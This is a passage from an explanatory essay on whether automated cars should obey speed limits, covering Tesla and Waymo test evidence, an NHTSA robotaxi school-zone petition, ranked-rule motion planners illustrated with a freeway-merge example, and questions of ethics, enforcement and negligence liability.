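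Tesla's tests on fixed routes in six European cities provide little evidence of how closely the system keeps to speed limits. It passed 649 of 652 school-zone tests. The stated criteria require compliance with traffic law, but a test counts as failed only when the safety driver judges it necessary to intervene, so the system could pass while driving 35 in a 30 zone if the driver thought that was harmless.

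### The Belgian test

The Belgian organisation johanna.be drove a Tesla for about 400 km and found that it averaged 44 km/h in 30 km/h zones. Lautier reports that the car exceeded the limit on 55% of the 30 km/h stretches tested. If the stretches were of equal length and the car kept to 30 km/h on the other 45%, it would have had to average about 55 km/h on the stretches where it exceeded the limit to reach 44 km/h overall. The reported average may therefore cover only part of the driving.

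On a residential street, driving at 44 km/h instead of 30 km/h makes a large difference to stopping distance. With a reaction time of 0.7 seconds and the same hard braking as in the earlier examples, a car stops in 11.7 metres from 30 km/h and 21.2 metres from 44 km/h. If a child steps out 12 metres ahead, the slower car stops just short, while the faster one hits the child at about 38 km/h.

The test was a small sample, covering 400 kilometres in one country, and a mobility campaign group chose the roads. But it measured the car's speed against the posted limit, which Tesla's study did not.

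Auto.cz points out that the testers used neither Speed Offset nor Contextual Max Speed. The car sped because its software used the wrong limit, most often 50 km/h. Cutting the margin from 50% to 10% does not correct that error, and removing the margin completely, as Sweden wants, would not either. The margin disputed in Brussels adds 3 km/h in a 30 km/h zone, while the error in the Belgian test could add 20 km/h. A reliable map of 30 km/h zones would probably slow the cars more on these streets than any agreement on the margin.

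### Robotaxis in school zones

A driver can correct a supervised Tesla that misses a 30 speed limit sign. Tesla's robotaxis have no driver to do this, and its Cybercab, which joined the paid service in Austin on 3 September 2026, has no steering wheel or pedals. Infobae repeats Electrek's point that a driver who selects the Mad Max profile stays responsible, whereas Tesla's system alone determines how fast a robotaxi passes a school.

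On 23 September, NHTSA received a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis exceed the posted limit in active school zones. Its Office of Defects Investigation opened file DP26010 on 9 October. The petition covers 2026 Model Y and Cybercab vehicles with the automated system engaged, which the agency estimates at about 1,000 cars. Tesla does not publish the size of its fleet, and independent counts in June found only a few dozen active cars. The agency's estimate may reflect the number of vehicles Tesla has certified in Texas rather than the number that carry passengers each day.

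There is little evidence. The petitioner supplied links to three social media videos, and the file lists four incidents, with no crashes, injuries or deaths. AutoSpies' *NHTSA Opens Probe For Tesla Robotaxis Speeding And Ignoring School Zones* attributes one of the four to a report to the agency and three to social media. Those three may be the same videos, in which case the file has less independent evidence than its totals suggest. It is also impossible to estimate how frequent such incidents are without knowing how often the cars drove through active school zones.

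A similar complaint arose earlier, when Tesla opened the Austin service in June 2025. Videos showed its cars exceeding the posted limit, and NHTSA said it was in contact with the company, according to UA.News' *NHTSA considers petition over alleged Tesla robotaxi speeding near schools*.

The petition is not yet a defect investigation. NHTSA has 120 days from receiving it, until 21 January 2027, to grant or deny it. If NHTSA grants the petition, it can open a formal investigation that might end in a recall. A denial would close the file without any penalty for Tesla, as La Opinión's *Tesla enfrenta nuevas dudas por sus robotaxis en zonas escolares* (2026) explains. On 2 December, the ten newest cases on NHTSA's public list went back to 23 October, and none was about Tesla.

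An investigation could obtain the car's own record of the speed limit it detected, which videos cannot show. If a robotaxi passed a school at 35 mph with a detected limit of 35, its software had missed the school zone, and the remedy is better maps or sign recognition. That fault resembles the Belgian one. If the car had detected a limit of 20 and still drove at 35, Tesla's software either allowed a margin or failed to enforce the limit. This would be harder to excuse, because no driver had asked for the extra speed.

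In 2025, NHTSA opened an investigation into red-light running by Tesla's supervised system. The investigation could also cover speeding, because the agency reserved the right to consider other traffic violations if evidence of them emerged.

A recall would not guarantee that cars would slow down outside schools. Waymo updated its software in November 2025 to stop its cars from passing school buses that had their red lights flashing, and filed a recall the next month. A year later, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the fix had worked, because most of the incidents it had identified happened after the update.

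## Ranked rules that allow limited exceptions

Engineers can rank a car's driving rules by importance, so that the car may break a lower rule only to keep a higher one. If avoiding collisions ranks above the speed limit and saving time ranks below it, the car may speed to avoid a crash but not to arrive sooner. Tesla's speed margin, by contrast, lets a car exceed the limit on any road, whether or not the extra speed protects anyone.

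### How the planner compares plans

The planner generates candidate plans, such as braking, holding its speed or changing lanes. It scores each plan on every rule, with zero for no breach and higher numbers for worse breaches. It then compares the plans on the top rule and keeps those with the lowest score. If several tie, it compares them on the second rule, and so on down the list until one plan is left. Mathematicians call this a lexicographic order because dictionaries sort words the same way, comparing second letters only when the first letters match.

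Roboticists developed the method for machines that cannot follow all their rules at once. Castro, Chaudhari and colleagues tested it on an automated golf cart in *Incremental Sampling-based Algorithm for Minimum-violation Motion Planning* (2013). When a stalled vehicle blocked its lane, the cart left the lane, overtook the vehicle and returned. *Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes the general aim as the "formally justifiable violation" of rules that differ in importance.

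Emilio Frazzoli, who worked on the golf cart, later applied the idea to road cars at the self-driving company nuTonomy. *Liability, Ethics, and Culture-Aware Behavior Specification using Rulebooks* (Censi, Slutsky and colleagues, 2019) defines a rule as a function that gives each possible outcome a violation score of zero or more. A rulebook is a set of such rules with priorities between them. In one example, a car is going too fast to stop for an obstacle, so it must either hit the obstacle or cross a double line. The rule against collisions ranks higher, so the car crosses the line.

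A rulebook does not forbid any plan outright, so a planner that uses one always has a least bad option. A planner with absolute constraints can run out of permitted plans, as in the earlier case of a speed limit that drops too suddenly.

### A merge at 66 mph

Suppose a car is travelling at the 65 mph limit on a ramp, and its lane ends in four seconds. The freeway lane beside it has one usable gap, with plenty of room at the front. A loaded lorry is following so closely on the ramp that it would hit the car if the car braked to a stop. The planner's rules require at least 10 metres between the car and any vehicle behind it.

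Merging at 65 mph would leave 9 metres. At 66 mph the car would travel 1.8 metres further in the four seconds, leaving 10.8 metres. The table also includes a merge at 75 mph and leaves out the brief time the car needs to change speed. The last column gives the time lost compared with merging at 75 mph, assuming 20 seconds for stopping.

| Plan | Short of the 10 metres | Over the limit | Time lost |
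|---|---|---|---|
| Merge at 65 mph | 1 m | 0 | 0.62 s |
| Merge at 66 mph | 0 | 1 mph | 0.55 s |
| Merge at 75 mph | 0 | 10 mph | 0 |
| Brake to a stop | 10 m (crash) | 0 | 20 s |

A planner with a fixed limit does not evaluate plans at 66 or 75. Both remaining plans leave too little room behind the car, so it selects the less dangerous one and merges at 65 with a gap of 9 metres.

A planner that uses cost terms adds up the penalties for each option and picks the lowest total. If the penalty is 100 for each missing metre, 10 for each mile per hour over the limit and 1 for each second lost, the totals from top to bottom are about 101, 11, 100 and 1,020, so the car merges at 66 mph. If the speeding penalty rises to 200 per mile per hour, the car merges at 65 mph. If the speeding penalty stays at 10 but the penalty for each second lost rises to 200, the car merges at 75 mph. The programmers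 can get any of the three merges by changing one penalty.

Ranking collision avoidance first, the speed limit second and progress third removes the need for weights. The plans to merge at 66 and 75 mph both score zero on the first rule, and the other two plans are eliminated. On the second rule, 66 is 1 mph over the limit and 75 is 10 mph over, so the car merges at 66 mph and the planner doesn't need to compare the time lost.

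This result depends on how the programmers score a breach of the limit. Censi and colleagues give three ways to do it. The crudest gives 0 for obeying the limit and 1 for breaking it, so 66 and 75 would tie on the second rule, and the car would choose 75 because it makes more progress. The second counts how long the car spends above the limit, which also produces a tie here, at four seconds each. Only the third, which multiplies that time by the size of the excess, makes the car choose 66.

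Suppose the vehicle behind the gap is 5 metres further back. Merging at 65 mph now leaves 14 metres, so all three merges score zero on collision avoidance, and the car merges at 65 because only that plan obeys the limit. Going faster would only save time, which ranks below the limit, so no amount of time saved could change the choice. The planner that adds a penalty of 200 for each second lost would still merge at 75. The ranked planner would also stay at 65 on the open road, even though driving at 75 would save 74 seconds over ten miles. Whenever a lawful plan is safe, a ranked planner obeys the limit just as a planner with a fixed limit does.

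The ranking can also be too strict. If the lorry were not there, the car could stop on the ramp without a collision. In the original case, where the car would have only 9 metres behind it at 65 mph, the ranking would then choose to stop, because it treats a 20-second delay as less serious than speeding by 1 mph. The car would then have to join 65 mph traffic from a standstill, and a planner that looks only a few seconds ahead would not count that danger.

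Some exceptions that look necessary are the result of late planning. *Predictive Traffic Rule Compliance using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives an example in which a car overtakes a long truck on the approach to a no-overtaking sign. A planner that looks only a short way ahead keeps every rule until the sign is close, and by then the car has no room to return to its lane. If the planner takes account of the sign as soon as the sensors detect it, the car returns to its lane in time. A merging planner that looks further ahead might likewise adjust the car's speed earlier on the ramp and not need to reach 66.

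### Faster planning in 2026

Searching for the best plan one rule at a time is slow. *Lexicographic Minimum-Violation Motion Planning using Signal Temporal Logic* (Halder, Kiltz and colleagues, 2026) replaces these searches with a single one. The method sorts the scores for each rule into numbered bands and combines the band numbers into one total.

In their example, a broken-down vehicle blocks the lane. Avoiding a collision ranks first, making progress second and staying in lane third. The total is

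s = 32c + 4p + l

where c is 0 or 1, p runs from 0 to 6 and l runs from 0 to 3. The worst possible breaches of the two lower rules add up to 27, so they can never outweigh a collision, which costs 32. Passing the vehicle and returning promptly to the lane scores 5. Staying in lane and making little progress scores 20, and a plan that ends in a collision scores 48. This is a weighted sum that behaves exactly like a ranking, which is possible because the bands are whole numbers with a known maximum.

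Halder and colleagues tested the method on 1,750 simulated traffic scenarios with 12 rules. The method took an average of 0.38 seconds to find a plan, compared with 4.9 seconds for the rule-by-rule search. At 65 mph, a car covers 11 metres in the shorter time and 142 metres in the longer. The rule-by-rule search failed to find a plan in 51.3% of the scenarios. When it succeeded, its plans were about as good as those from Halder and colleagues' method.

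Even 0.38 seconds is longer than the simulation's 0.2-second time steps, and that was on a powerful workstation. Halder and colleagues had not yet tested the planner on a real road.

In the ranking of 12 rules, the speed limit comes below avoiding collisions, keeping a safe distance and staying in lane, but above keeping traffic flowing and keeping to a schedule. A car with this ranking could exceed the limit to keep a safe distance, but not to help traffic flow. The software uses the ranking only after an ordinary planner has failed to find a plan that keeps every rule.

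### The European Commission's experts

A planner that can break the law in a controlled way still needs permission to do so. In 2020 a group of 14 experts advised the European Commission on the ethics of automated vehicles. Bonnefon, Černy and colleagues (2020), in *Ethics of Connected and Automated Vehicles*, call traffic rules "a means to road safety, not an end in themselves". Their fourth recommendation asks lawmakers and researchers to identify, with data from manufacturers, the situations in which strict obedience would make the road less safe. For each one, they offer three options:

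- Lawmakers change the rule, so that the car can act safely without breaking it.
- The car hands control to a person, who decides whether to break the rule.
- The car breaks the rule itself, provided it can explain why, and the courts decide afterwards whether safety justified it.

Comfort and efficiency do not count as justification for an exception, so the German transport ministry's reason for accepting a 10% margin, smoother traffic, would not be enough.

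In the merge example, a rule change could let the car slightly exceed the limit for a few seconds while joining a freeway. Handing over control would not work, because Bonnefon and colleagues accept a handover only if the person has enough time and information to decide responsibly. Nobody could understand the situation and act within four seconds. The third option suits a ranked planner, which can report which higher rule it was keeping.

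The recommendation does not specify how much safer the unlawful plan must be. It also leaves open whether a machine can weigh one legal or ethical norm against another, and calls for research on the question.

### An ethical goal function

Three of the 14 experts, Marieke Martens, Paula Palade and Nick Reed, proposed an answer the next year with two co-authors in *Ethics of automated vehicles* (Reed, Leiman and colleagues, 2021). They argue that new traffic rules for automated cars would not solve the problem, because nobody can write a rule for every situation in advance. They also argue that training on examples would not solve it, because crashes are too rare for any set of recordings to cover them all, and a system that has only copied behaviour cannot justify what it did.

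They want society to agree instead on an ethical goal function, a formula that rates how good or bad each possible result is, which the car uses to choose between actions. Elected lawmakers would be responsible for the function after consulting the public. An international body such as the United Nations forum on road traffic safety would design the framework, and a ministry in each country would set the values. A car would switch to another country's function at the border. Manufacturers could make their cars feel sporty or comfortable within the function's bounds, but owners could not alter it.

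Speeding is one of their two test cases. They drew on a 2018 consultation by the Law Commission of England and Wales, which had 178 respondents, including carmakers, police forces and private individuals. Some respondents thought an automated car should never speed. This group argued that police tolerate slight speeding because old speedometers were inaccurate and people's attention lapses, and that neither reason applies to a computer. They also argued that a driver who needs to speed to complete a manoeuvre should abandon it or not start it.

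Others would allow speeding in particular cases, such as to finish overtaking before oncoming traffic arrives or to slow down smoothly when the limit drops. Some also wanted automated cars to match faster traffic, so that frustrated drivers would not overtake them dangerously. None of them wanted automated cars to go much faster than the limit, and they did not support speeding just because a passenger asked.

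Reed and colleagues conclude that rules cannot settle even a simple matter like speeding. With a goal function, the car would calculate which speed had the highest value, given the risk of collision, the road, the weather and the behaviour of other road users. Co-author Leon Kester says in Flinders University's *How robots can rule roads* that the car would do this "within predefined boundaries", without a list of every scenario.

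However, a goal function needs more agreement than a rule does. Respondents who disagree about whether a car may ever speed are unlikely to agree on how many metres of clearance are worth 1 mph. Reed and colleagues reply that laws need only a democratic process, not unanimous support. They suggest that people could try a proposed function in simulation before lawmakers adopt it, and that governments could revise it using results from real roads.

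A second difficulty is that Reed and colleagues do not write out such a function, so nobody can check which speed it would produce at the merge. Depending on its values, it could produce 65, 66 or 75, like the planner that adds up costs. They want safety to come before comfort and travel time, and report that everyone who voted in an online poll at a 2021 conference on automated driving agreed. That would make the function partly a ranking. But they doubt that anyone can define in advance which situations are exceptional enough to require it. If the function applied all the time, the car would recalculate on every road whether to obey the limit, unless the limit were one of Kester's boundaries.

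### Who fixes the order

Censi and colleagues also think that regulators, rather than engineers, should set the most important priorities, those concerning safety and liability, after a public debate, and that manufacturers should settle the rest. The researchers consider only the top priority, human safety, to be beyond dispute. nuTonomy's cars used about 15 rules, but they estimate that covering all the rules in Massachusetts or Singapore would take about 200, including minor ones such as not scaring farm animals.

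One of their experiments shows how much the order of the rules matters. They gave the planner input indicating that two oncoming vehicles had appeared 12 metres ahead, one in the car's own lane and one in the opposite lane. The car was doing 21 mph and could not stop in time. When all collisions counted equally, the car swerved into the opposite lane, where it had more distance to brake and would hit the oncoming vehicle at a lower speed. When collisions that would be the car's own fault ranked above those caused by others, it stayed in its lane, where the impact would be harder. A company that chose the second order would reduce its liability but expose the people in both vehicles to a harder collision.

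Halder and colleagues rank the rules in two different orders in the same paper. In the example of the broken-down vehicle, progress ranks above staying in lane, so the car drives around it. In their list of 12 rules, staying in lane ranks above keeping to a schedule, so the car would wait behind the vehicle. Neither order is obviously wrong, but many streets would be blocked if every car in a city used the second.

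The ranking could also come from existing law. Gerdes, who had earlier leaned towards treating traffic law as a cost, returned to the question with engineers at Ford, whose corporate policy is "Always follow the law". That work led to D'Amato, Dancel and colleagues' *Exceptional Driving Principles for Autonomous Vehicles* (2022). According to Stanford HAI's *Designing Ethical Self-Driving Cars*, Gerdes believes that the answer is already in the traffic laws and in how courts interpret them. If so, lawmakers would not have to invent a new function. But courts usually judge one driver's conduct after the event, while a planner needs a ranking that covers cases no court has heard. Adding a rule about a passenger's health would again raise the question of where to rank it and who decides.

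### Small gains on a high rule

Under a strict ranking, even the smallest improvement on a higher rule outweighs any breach of a lower one. Halder and colleagues give the example of two plans with scores of (3.005, 100) and (3.006, 2), where lower is better. The first plan ranks higher because it is better by 0.001 on the top rule, although it is far worse on the second rule.

The merge example has the same weakness. If the programmers require 25 metres behind the car instead of 10, the lowest whole-number speed that leaves enough room is 74 mph. The car would drive at 74 because at 73 it would be 1.7 metres short, and any shortfall on the top rule outweighs the speed limit. A change that seems cautious would therefore raise the car's excess over the limit from 1 mph to 9 mph.

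Bands are meant to reduce this sensitivity. Halder and colleagues suggest that exceeding a limit by 0.5 km/h is practically the same as exceeding it by 1 km/h, while exceeding it by 10 km/h is much worse. If two plans fall into the same band on a high-ranked rule, the car compares them on the next rule. But in their scheme a score of exactly zero has its own band, so a plan that fully keeps the top rule still beats one that breaks it slightly. Bands would therefore not stop the car from choosing 74.

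Engineers could widen the zero band so that a shortfall of a metre or two counted as none. The car in the original merge would then stay at 65 and accept a distance of 9 metres. That seems reasonable, but it effectively lowers the required distance. Wider bands also hide real differences. When Halder and colleagues tested different numbers of bands on 10,000 artificial problems, fewer bands generally produced results further from those of the exact ranking. Programmers still have to decide how small a difference in safety can be ignored, which is close to the judgement they would have made in setting weights.

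A fixed cap on the exception deals with the problem more directly. If the car may never exceed the limit by more than 3 mph, it merges at 68 mph with a gap of 14 metres behind it, even though the programmers asked for 25 metres. Waymo's example of driving at 68 mph in a 65 mph zone would fit such a cap.

### Uncertain predictions

The merge example treats every vehicle's position in four seconds as known, but a real planner has to predict it. Halder and colleagues' software assumes that other vehicles keep their current velocity. At one simulated intersection, a driver who had shown no sign of moving pulled out, and the automated car had to brake hard.

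*Risk-Aware Rulebooks for Multi-Objective Trajectory Evaluation under Uncertainty* (2026) extends ranked rules to plans with uncertain outcomes. The simplest approach would score each plan by its probability of a collision. Suppose the planner estimates 0.30% for merging at 65 and 0.29% for merging at 66. Under a strict ranking, the car would speed to lower the estimated probability by 0.01 percentage points, a difference much smaller than the likely error in the estimate.

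The same score could also stop the car from going anywhere. Driving slightly slower usually reduces the chance of a serious collision slightly, and staying parked reduces it to almost nothing. If any reduction in risk outranks progress, the car never sets off. The programmers therefore need a threshold below which they treat a risk as zero. If they set it too high, the car ignores real dangers, but if they set it too low, it will repeatedly exceed the limit for tiny reductions in risk.

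Another reason to cap the exception is that wrong predictions do more harm as the permitted excess grows. If a car speeds up to get clear of a vehicle that isn't there, going 1 mph over the limit does little harm, but at 10 mph over it needs much more room to stop for a real obstacle.

### Exceptions that widen with use

Some respondents cited by Reed and colleagues feared that any tolerance would become "the de facto speed limit". That is a strong objection to a permanent margin above the limit, which drivers can use at any time. But a ranked planner has no such margin and returns to the limit as soon as a lawful plan is safe again.

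The exception can still grow if a company changes what counts as a danger. If programmers add the risk of being struck from behind to the top rule, the car may speed for as long as the traffic does. Collision avoidance would still rank above the speed limit, but the car would drive at 75 on the open road. Regulators should therefore examine how a company scores collisions as well as how it orders its rules.

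Some respondents proposed limiting each exception to 5 or 10 seconds and varying the permitted excess speed by location. Either time limit would be long enough for the merge, which takes four seconds. But the rule would also have to limit repeated exceptions, because a car that speeds for 10 seconds in every minute is speeding for a sixth of the journey. A regulator could require the company to report how many exceptions its cars make per thousand miles. If the number rises after a software update, either the roads have become more dangerous or the software is applying the exception more broadly.

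### Explaining and recording each exception

Halder and colleagues want a safety operator or an automatic checking system to approve each deliberate violation before the car carries it out. If the operator or system refuses, the car falls back on a manoeuvre that at least avoids a collision. A person would have time to approve driving round a broken-down vehicle, but not speeding during a four-second merge, so brief speeding would need an automatic check and a human review afterwards.

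Bonnefon and colleagues ask for a record of every situation in which a car chooses to break a rule, while respecting privacy. For the merge, a useful record would contain the detected limit, the plans the software compared, their scores on each rule, the car's top speed and how long it spent above the limit. It should also cover the approach to the ramp, so that an investigator can tell whether earlier braking would have avoided the problem.

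With a ranked planner, the company can simply explain that the car rejected 65 mph because that plan left a gap of 9 metres behind the car instead of 10. With a weighted sum, the company would also have to defend the weights. *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning* (2025), a survey of research on lawful automated driving, describes monitoring software that checks whether a recognised exception justified a violation. The survey compares these exceptions to necessity, the legal defence that breaking a rule prevented a greater harm. Reed and colleagues think a manufacturer could use the goal function in the same way after a crash, to show that the car had acted as society had asked.

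But a record of the planner's scores shows only what the software calculated. If the sensors falsely detected a lorry, the scores would still make the speeding look justified. Investigators would also need the camera and radar recordings to check whether the danger was real.

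## Whether automated cars owe stricter obedience than human drivers

A car whose rules rank avoiding a crash above obeying the speed limit can exceed the limit for a few seconds in an emergency and obey it for the rest of the journey. Human drivers also speed when there is no emergency. Someone who drives at 65 in a 55 mph zone along with everyone else is breaking the law, but few people would call him a bad driver. Anyone who would condemn a company for programming its cars to do the same needs to explain why the cars should be held to a stricter standard.

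### One decision for thousands of cars

A human driver usually speeds without much thought, while a company decides in advance whether its cars will speed and has time to consult the crash data. The company's decision then applies to every trip its cars make.

Suppose that cars keeping to a 55 mph limit have one fatal crash per 100 million miles, and that driving at 65 nearly doubles this, an estimate based on the Power Model for freeways. Someone who drives 12,000 miles a year at the higher speed would cause, on average, one extra fatal crash in about 8,500 years. A fleet of 4,488 cars, the size of Waymo's, would cover 164 million miles a year if each car drove 100 miles a day. At the higher speed, it would have one or two extra fatal crashes a year on average. These are round numbers, and the Power Model describes whole streams of traffic rather than single cars. Even so, a company running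 such a fleet can't sincerely believe that nothing will happen if its cars speed, as a single driver can.

Scale does not make each mile more dangerous, though. About 14,000 ordinary drivers speeding over the same distance would cause as many deaths and save as much time as the fleet. The company differs from those drivers because it controls every car in its fleet. Tesla could disable rolling stops in 53,822 cars with one software update, while no single step would change how 14,000 people drive.

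Newly Possible's *Ideal enforcement*, an essay on how companies help to enforce the law, points out that some carmakers, fleet operators and ride-hailing companies could in theory already prevent speeding in the human-driven vehicles they oversee. If the power to stop speeding creates a duty to do so, these companies have that duty too.

### Fines, prison and permits

Philip Koopman argues that tickets and the threat of jail deter people but not automated cars. His argument helps explain why society can be lenient with human drivers. They have reasons not to drive much faster than the limit, since they could be fined, lose their licence or be hurt in a crash. The engineers who choose a robotaxi's speed don't face that physical risk, because they are not in the car. In a presentation to San Francisco's transport authority, Koopman (2023) said that computer drivers should be accountable just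 as human drivers are, and noted that states license computer drivers without testing how well they drive.

Punishment doesn't work very well on people either. The Streetsblog SF opinion piece reports that some drivers in New York City collected more than 100 school-zone speeding violations in a calendar year and still had their licences.

Companies can also lose a great deal. In October 2023, California suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, after one of its cars dragged a pedestrian whom another vehicle had hit. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxis the next year. A speaker quoted in Harvard Law School's *Regulating driverless cars* said this one incident killed the company. The crash was not the only reason for the suspension, however, because the state had also accused Cruise of misrepresenting safety information.

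Waymo's response to the freeway ban in November 2026 suggests the same. The company stopped freeway driving in all five areas where its cars used freeways, although only two of them, the San Francisco Bay Area and Los Angeles County, are in California (Aguilar Prieto, 2026, *Waymo pauses all US freeway operations of its self-driving cars*). According to Engadget, losing the freeways could change the routes, length and cost of its rides.

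However, these penalties followed serious danger, and neither case shows that a company would fear the consequences of driving 5 mph over the limit. Koopman said a fine of several hundred dollars means little to a large technology company, according to Speedway Media's *Who Gets a Ticket When a Driverless Car Is Pulled Over?* (2026). He thought a documented record of violations would matter more, because it lets a regulator act on a pattern.

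Philosophers have raised a related worry about a "retribution gap". When an automated car kills someone, people may want to punish a wrongdoer but find nobody who fits. Nyholm (2017) answers in *Attributing Agency to Automated Systems* that the car acts together with the people who can control and update it, so those people remain responsible. *The Retribution-Gap and Responsibility-Loci Related to Robots*, a reply to him, objects that many people may contribute to the result without obviously collaborating.

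Responsibility is easier to assign for a speeding policy than in most cases, because somebody has to approve the policy. A regulator could require the company to name that person and keep a record of the decision. Koopman's argument therefore mainly supports effective penalties. It supports exact obedience where such penalties are missing, as they are nearly everywhere for slight speeding.

### Risk to people outside the car

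When a robotaxi speeds, the passenger arrives sooner and the company can pick up its next fare earlier. Pedestrians and cyclists share the danger without benefiting or consenting. Their lack of consent counts against speeding by human drivers too, but the company's position is worse, mainly because it would earn money from the added risk on every trip.

Koopman and William Widen, a law professor, say an automated car must meet several standards at once. It must cause less harm overall than human driving in comparable conditions, avoid driving negligently, and limit any shift of risk onto vulnerable people. Under these standards, a company can't use a good average to excuse a particular danger. Even if Waymo's cars crash 68% less often than human drivers, that would not entitle them to pass pedestrians at 40 mph in a 30 mph zone.

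The objection is weaker on a freeway, which has no pedestrians. A driver doing 75 has little reason to object to a robotaxi doing the same. But a driver who keeps to 65 can still object, as can a patrol officer on the shoulder or a crew repairing the road.

Brad Templeton would let the person using the car choose its speed and take moral responsibility for it. Templeton thought this both better and more likely than a programmed limit, since people love controlling their cars. That choice gives the police someone to blame, but pedestrians still have no say, and robotaxi passengers can't set the speed. Templeton would also restrict speeding to situations where the car is rated safe for the conditions and most of the traffic is already going that fast. This restriction would prevent much of the danger on city streets, but speeding cars would still need more distance to brake on freeways.

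### What the police let pass

British police guidance has long suggested taking no action until a driver exceeds the limit by 10% plus 2 mph, or 35 in a 30 zone and 79 on a 70 mph motorway. Americans are unlikely to get a ticket for driving less than 10 mph over the limit. If a human driver can do 64 in a 55 zone without consequences, a self-driving car held to 55 is under a stricter law in practice.

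The tolerance, though, affects when drivers are punished and doesn't give them permission to speed. An article in Streetsblog SF argues that drivers have come to treat an enforcement norm as a guide to how they should drive. It also cites an NHTSA estimate that speeding contributes to roughly 30% of American road deaths, about as many as drunk driving.

Some reasons for leniency toward speeding, such as lapses of attention, don't apply to a computer, and a company that sets its cars to drive 9 mph over the limit does so deliberately. But police equipment can be slightly inaccurate and officers have more urgent work whether or not a car has a driver, so it would be pointless to stop a self-driving car for briefly reaching 56 mph on a downhill stretch of a 55 mph road.

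A small tolerance makes sense for automated cars, provided the company doesn't build it into the target speed. Where the limit is 55 mph, a car aiming for 55 can drift by 1 mph and stay within the tolerance. A car aiming for 64 that drifts up by 1 mph reaches the speed at which a human driver would expect a ticket.

It is also not clear that holding automated cars to a stricter standard would be unfair to anyone. Software has no claim to be treated the same as human drivers, and passengers would lose only a little time.

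### Mixed traffic

Drivers expect the cars around them to keep up, so an automated car that doesn't may cause trouble even if it breaks no rule. In a 2018 discussion of this problem, the philosophers Sven Nyholm and Jilles Smids describe automated cars as optimisers, which seek the safest and most efficient way to drive and follow the rules strictly. They describe human drivers as satisficers, who drive just well enough to get where they are going and bend the rules along the way.

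These styles make it hard for people and automated cars to predict each other. Drivers are used to other human drivers, so they may expect the car ahead to start rolling when its software is still waiting. To drive smoothly among both, people would need to switch between two sets of expectations. They also can't settle a misunderstanding with an automated car through eye contact or a wave, as they can with another person.

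The usual proposal is to make automated cars drive more like people. A consultant to the Dutch transport ministry suggested "naughty software" that breaks rules where many drivers do. Nyholm and Smids reject this approach for speeding because speeding raises the risk far above the level society has democratically agreed to. When human and automated driving styles conflict, they would take the morally and legally better one as the standard for both.

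They discuss two alternatives. The first is for a human to help the automated car in difficult traffic, as long as an ordinary person can manage the task. This would help little with speed, since a person who took over just to go faster would still be breaking the limit. The second is to fit ordinary cars with technology that keeps them to the limit, so that human driving conforms to automated driving. If everyone drove 55 on the open road, the automated car would no longer hold up other drivers.

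Some drivers would see being required to use a speed limiter as an attack on their freedom. Nyholm and Smids mention a Canadian truck driver who went to court over such an order. They answer that people have no legal or moral freedom to speed, so a limiter removes only their physical ability to do it.

A subtler objection is that speed limiters fail to respect drivers' dignity. Some legal theorists think the law respects people by letting them apply it to themselves, and a limiter takes that choice away. Nyholm and Smids reply that drivers would still have many other rules to apply for themselves, and that protecting people's lives also respects their dignity. They add that if automated cars prove much safer, people who still drive themselves will have a duty to take extra precautions, such as accepting a limiter. A stronger proposal in legal scholarship is that courts should judge careless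 drivers by the computer's standard once computers are safer than people.

Since July 2024, all new cars sold in the European Union must have intelligent speed assistance, which warns the driver or eases off the accelerator when the car exceeds the detected limit. The driver can override it, so many cars will still speed. Bringing traffic close to the limit would probably take a long time, because the Swedish estimate is that more than 70% of cars would need automatic speed limiting.

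Until then, automated cars that strictly obey the limit will share the road with people who speed. *Human–machine coordination in mixed traffic as a problem of Meaningful Human Control* (2023) observes that every proposed way of coordinating the two compromises values such as safety, democracy or accountability. Nyholm and Smids do not measure how many crashes the mismatch causes. On city streets, at least, other vehicles do not seem to rear-end Waymo's cars more often than they rear-end human-driven ones.

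Their appeal to democracy is also open to challenge. Elected governments set the limits, but they choose not to pay for more enforcement even though they know drivers exceed them. Society may therefore have really accepted the risk of driving at the limit plus the tolerance. The best answer is that lawmakers could raise the limit openly, as in Alain Kornhauser's idea of posting 64 instead of 55. If they are unwilling to vote for that, a company should not assume they have agreed to it.

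### Negligence without a driver

A person who sues over a crash injury usually has to show that the driver was negligent, or careless. Under the American doctrine of negligence per se, the court treats breaking a safety law as negligence in itself, provided that the law was meant to prevent that kind of accident and protect people like the victim. The victim must also show that the violation caused the injury.

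In Waymo's stopping example, a car doing 30 mph stops just short of an object that a car doing 35 would hit. If the object were a pedestrian and the limit 30, it would be easy to show that speeding caused the collision. If the pedestrian had stepped out only 20 feet ahead of the car, a driver with the same reaction time would have hit her before starting to brake, even at 30. A speeding driver could then argue that speeding did not cause the collision, though it might have made her injuries worse.

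California's Evidence Code treats negligence per se as a presumption, which a driver can rebut by showing that he did what a sensible person trying to obey the law would have done. The state makes an exception for prima facie limits, such as 25 mph in residential districts. Exceeding one does not by itself prove negligence, so the victim has to show that the speed was careless in the circumstances. In a civil case, a robotaxi company could therefore have more room to defend driving at 30 mph on a quiet residential street than at 70 mph on a freeway with a 65 mph maximum.

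It is harder to say who is negligent when nobody is driving. In the Center for Auto Safety podcast *Part 1 with Philip Koopman and William H. Widen*, Koopman says the answer depends on which state the car is in. Widen describes a Washington State bill that, as drafted, would make the automated driving system itself the driver, and says it is hard to know how a court would treat that.

Without a driver to sue, a victim may have to rely on product liability and prove that the car was defective. That can require experts to examine the software and show how it should have worked. Koopman argues in *A Liability (Duty of Care) Approach for Automated Vehicles in Three Parts* (2023) that product liability is poorly suited to everyday road accidents, and that using negligence law would be less disruptive.

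Koopman and Widen, in *Liability Rules for Automated Vehicles*, propose a legal fiction called the "Computer Driver". A court would compare its behaviour with that of an attentive, unimpaired human driver and find it negligent if it took less care. The manufacturer would be responsible for the computer's duty of care. A victim would need to show only that the car drove badly, as in a case against a human driver. Widen and Koopman (2023), in *Winning the Imitation Game*, add that the Computer Driver category would keep liability with the states, which already regulate drivers, instead of shifting it to the federal government, which regulates equipment.

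This standard does not by itself require exact obedience to the speed limit. A jury might decide that an attentive driver would have done 65 with the rest of the traffic on a 55 mph road. If negligence per se also applied to the computer driver, the company would be in a much weaker position, because the speeding would already count as careless. The company would also have trouble claiming that the speeding was an accident, since its own software would contain the policy that allowed it.

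### California's notices of noncompliance

In September 2025, an officer in San Bruno, California, stopped a Waymo car for an illegal U-turn and had nobody to cite. Since 1 July 2026, California police have been able to issue a notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance instead. The California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026) announced the rules in April and described the notices as a way to cite the company for moving violations.

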